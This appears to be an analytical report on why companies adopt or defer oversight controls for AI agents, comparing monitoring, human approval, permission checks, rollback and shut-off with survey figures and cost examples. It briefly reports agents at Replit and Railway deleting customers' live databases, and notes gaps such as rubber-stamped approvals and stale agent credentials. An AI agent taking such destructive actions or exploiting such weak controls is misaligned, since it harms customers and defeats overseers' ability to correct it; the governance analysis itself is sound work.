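Some controls spread because companies get them without making a separate purchase. In August 2026, Anthropic made Claude Code's automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans and stopped charging for the extra computing it uses. Garner Health had to choose the check itself, and used a central setting to make it the default for all 550 employees.

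Other suppliers have built similar checks into their coding agents. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that sessions using its automatic reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats using its version are interrupted at least once. Both figures are self-reported and measure convenience, not harm prevented.

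Bundling works less well when a control depends on facts that only the customer knows. Amazon Web Services (AWS) supplies tools for enforcing permissions and filtering agents' actions, but it tells customers to begin by sorting actions into those an agent may take alone, those that require a notification and those that require approval. AWS cannot know that a shop wants a supervisor to see refunds above $500. This may help explain why only 34% of organisations check an agent's permissions at the moment it acts, according to Compare the Cloud's *Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Are Scoped Correctly. Two-Thirds Haven't Actually Checked*. Most of the others rely on periodic reviews or on permissions they set once.

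### Speed and records

People tend to stop supporting controls that interrupt them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted an automatic check because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks altogether.

Slow approval of whole projects has a similar effect. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AWS study based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations applied reviews designed for six-month projects to work that took days. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking for it. EconoTimes also reports an IBM survey in which 75% of respondents said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action involving AI.

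Human approval is one of the controls that organisations most often report, even though it slows work down. One reason may be that the people who benefit from it are not the people it slows down. A compliance manager who requires approval gets a rule and a record, while an engineer gets interrupted. Approval can therefore be much more common in policies than in practice.

A log of human approvals is useful to a company apart from the review itself. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging each approval with the time and the reviewer's identity, as evidence of oversight for compliance. It also warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping. A reviewer who approves a refund without reading it produces the same log entry as one who checks the order, so an auditor who asks only for the log gives the company no reason to pay for the checking.

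Managers do have auditors and regulators in mind. HFS Research's *Autonomy requires trust in AI*, produced with the services company Genpact, asked 545 senior executives what made it hard to trust agents to act on their own. Of these, 35% cited compliance or regulatory exposure, 34% damage to reputation, 32% a lack of mature testing methods and 31% unclear accountability. The gaps are too small to rank these concerns, but executives worried about answering for an agent about as often as they worried about testing it.

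Records can't fully explain which controls organisations buy either. A permission check at each action can produce an excellent record of what an agent tried to do and which rule applied, but most organisations still don't have such a check.

### Rare failures, many systems and missing owners

Rollback shows how a valuable control can look like a waste of money. Suppose an agent handles 120,000 tasks a year, and one task in 200,000 causes a $500,000 loss that rollback would fully reverse. The expected loss is $300,000 a year, so a rollback system that costs $50,000 a year saves $250,000 a year on average. But in 55% of years no such failure happens, and the manager who paid for the system can't point to any loss it reversed.

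The usual measures of success make this worse. When HFS Research asked executives which metrics they prioritised in judging the return on agents, 32% chose cost savings or reduced manual effort and 14% chose accuracy or quality. Neither metric records the disasters that were avoided. The public cases also fit this explanation. Replit and Railway improved their recovery options only after agents had deleted customers' live databases.

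Companies buy fire insurance even though they benefit from it as rarely as they would from rollback. Insurance takes one signed contract, and a lender may insist on it. Rollback requires work on every system that an agent can change, and often nobody outside the company asks for it.

Even finding out which actions can be undone takes effort. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorted agents' tools into five classes of reversibility. Co-author Shaad Sufi reviewed 150 tools and kept the draft class for only 75. Two tools, for setting up payment recipients and converting currency, could not be rated without more information about how they worked. Most of Sufi's ratings began as an AI system's proposals, which Sufi approved in batches, so the result does not measure how often independent experts would agree. But some of the differences between the draft classes and Sufi's ratings came from practical questions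 any company would face, such as who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider has already seen the effect, as when a customer has read a wrong message.

Permission checks and isolation also require work on many systems. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) lists barriers to using agents that were found in earlier research, including old and proprietary systems, accountability and missing governance. Anthropic considers isolating an agent's tools safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. A team can start recording an agent's steps in one place, but checking every payment, file change and email may involve three departments.

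Those departments may not agree on who should do the work. *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026), which surveyed 2,000 executives in 33 countries and regions, found that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. In the same survey, 70% of technology executives said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. IBM sells tools for governing AI, and technology executives have their own reasons to say they carry blame without control. The finding would be stronger if the heads of other departments had agreed with them.

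In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or manage AI systems. They found that limited training, uneven support from employers and a lack of tools suited to daily work remained substantial barriers to responsible practice. Most of the studies concern responsible use of AI in general, so they cannot show why a company lacks a particular agent control. They suggest that telling staff to be responsible achieves little if employers don't give them the time or tools.

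### Five controls compared

The table applies the six explanations to five controls. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not survey results.

| | Monitoring | Human approval | Permissions checked at each action | Rollback | Shut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes with a platform | Often | Often | The tools do, the rules don't | Mainly for code and some databases | Only for the platform's own agents |
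| Produces records others ask for | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only when tested | Only when tested |
| Leaves work at normal speed | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes, until someone uses it |
| Pays off only after a rare failure | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Needs changes across many systems | Few for basic logs | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes, if agents share accounts |
| Lacks a clear owner | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Often | Often |

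The surveys suggest that monitoring and human approval are more common than permission checks at each action. Their results conflict on shut-off controls, and they have no comparable figure for rollback. Concern about speed explains this pattern poorly, because approval is common even though it slows work, and shut-off controls are often untested even though they don't slow work when unused. The number of systems a control involves fits the pattern best. The lack of a single owner fits almost as well, partly because a control that crosses several departments is less likely to have one.

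Five controls are too few to tell six explanations apart. A better test would compare adoption of one control across companies that differ in only one respect. For example, outsiders could estimate the effect of bundling if Anthropic published how many customers used the automatic check on plans where it was the default and on otherwise similar plans where it was not.

A supplier's product may also be only part of a control, as with shut-off. A platform can provide a button that stops its own agent, but the shop also needs to know whether the engineer on duty may press it and who will answer customers while the agent is off, and those answers may come from different departments.

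### Do better controls save money?

In EY (2026), 64% of organisations with full control coverage named savings as a leading benefit, against 39% of the rest. This link would give companies a reason to buy controls even if failures were rare. According to EconoTimes, 60% of organisations with full coverage also put efficiency gains into new products, services or business models, against 50% of the rest.

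Both results are correlations, and good management alone could produce the first. Suppose 75% of well-managed organisations name savings as a leading benefit, compared with 30% of the rest, regardless of their controls. If 76% of the organisations with full coverage are well managed, compared with 20% of the others, the survey would show 64% and 39% even if the controls had saved nothing.

Management would have to differ greatly between the groups to explain the whole gap, so controls may still account for part of it. A company could test this by adding a control in some randomly chosen departments six months before the others, then comparing costs and errors. Anthropic's figure for how much more auto mode's business users produce has the same weakness, because those customers may already have been faster before they used it.

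### When waiting makes sense

A control may cost more than the errors it could prevent. If the agent in the first example drafted internal notes and a failure cost $10, the expected loss would be 50 cents per task. Review at $2 per task would not be worth paying for even if it caught every failure.

Many agents also have too little authority to need every control. In HFS Research's survey, the most advanced agents at 43% of companies only assisted staff or made recommendations, leaving the decisions to people. A company whose agents only read records and suggest answers has little to roll back. Its managers may be limiting what agents can do because they lack confidence in recovery. One financial executive suggested this to HFS Research, describing hesitation over actions that "can’t be quietly reversed". In that case, restricting the agent substitutes for rollback and often costs less.

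Immature products give buyers another reason to wait. Suppose a company could pay $60,000 for an automatic check now or expect its supplier to include one free of charge in six months. Waiting is better if the check would prevent $2,000 of losses a month, or $12,000 in total, but buying now is better if it would prevent $20,000 a month, or $120,000 in total. Anthropic did stop charging for its check, but a company can't count on such changes arriving on time. The results in *Shall We Approve?* also suggest that a buyer who chose a text-based check early might soon want to replace it with one that examines a command's effects.

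A company can defer a control until it gives the agent the authority that makes the control necessary. Markovic describes how the Brazilian bank Bradesco sorts AI projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must take part. These criteria determine the level of risk and the controls required. The AWS study and Google both recommend giving agents more freedom in stages. With this approach, a refund agent that only drafts decisions could start without rollback, but the company would have to decide how to recover wrong payments before letting the agent issue refunds.

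### When waiting is neglect

The same arguments no longer hold when an agent gains authority but its controls stay the same. IBM's technology executives expected the number of agents they deploy to rise by 38% by 2027. A small software change may allow an agent that began by suggesting refunds to pay them, possibly without anyone reconsidering whether it needs rollback.

A general lack of money is a weak excuse for deferring controls. HFS Research found that agents took 7.2% of technology budgets on average and that companies planned to raise this spending by 38% over the next year. According to MarketScale, IBM's respondents expected AI to grow from just under 15% of IT budgets in 2025 to nearly 25% in 2027. None of these figures separates out spending on controls, so they cannot show that companies spend too little on them. But 85% of IBM's respondents lacked a full, up-to-date view of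 their AI spending, so many companies probably could not say what their controls cost or compare that cost with the losses prevented.

Organisations sometimes defer controls they already know about. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study based on interviews with developers of agents, distinguishes between awareness of a risk, motivation to address it and ability to do so. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) interviewed security staff about language models. Nearly all of them recommended supplying a model with relevant documents to reduce invented answers, but only one reported doing so. Participants who recommended running models on a company's own computers to prevent data leaks used commercial cloud models themselves. They knew of these safeguards, but the interviews don't establish whether they lacked the motivation or the means to adopt them. Some may also have been too early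 in their use of the models to need them.

Neglect is easiest to recognise when the missing control is easy to apply. According to Compare the Cloud, whose figures match those of the EMA survey, companies had paused or abandoned 31% of agent pilots, and many of these still had working credentials. Cancelling the credentials of an agent that nobody uses sacrifices no benefit and does not require a mature product. Most likely, the pilot's team moved on and no one else took responsibility for it.

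A shop can make a similar calculation for shut-off rehearsals. If its refund agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, it decides about 14 an hour. A fault that made every decision wrong, at $50 each, would cost about $700 an hour. Suppose the shop rehearsed twice a year, at a total cost of $800 in staff time, and this cut the time needed to stop the agent from six hours to one. The shop would save about $3,500 each time such a fault occurred, so the rehearsals would pay for themselves if the fault occurred once every four years. A bank whose agent makes larger payments could justify rehearsals for a fault it expected once in a century.
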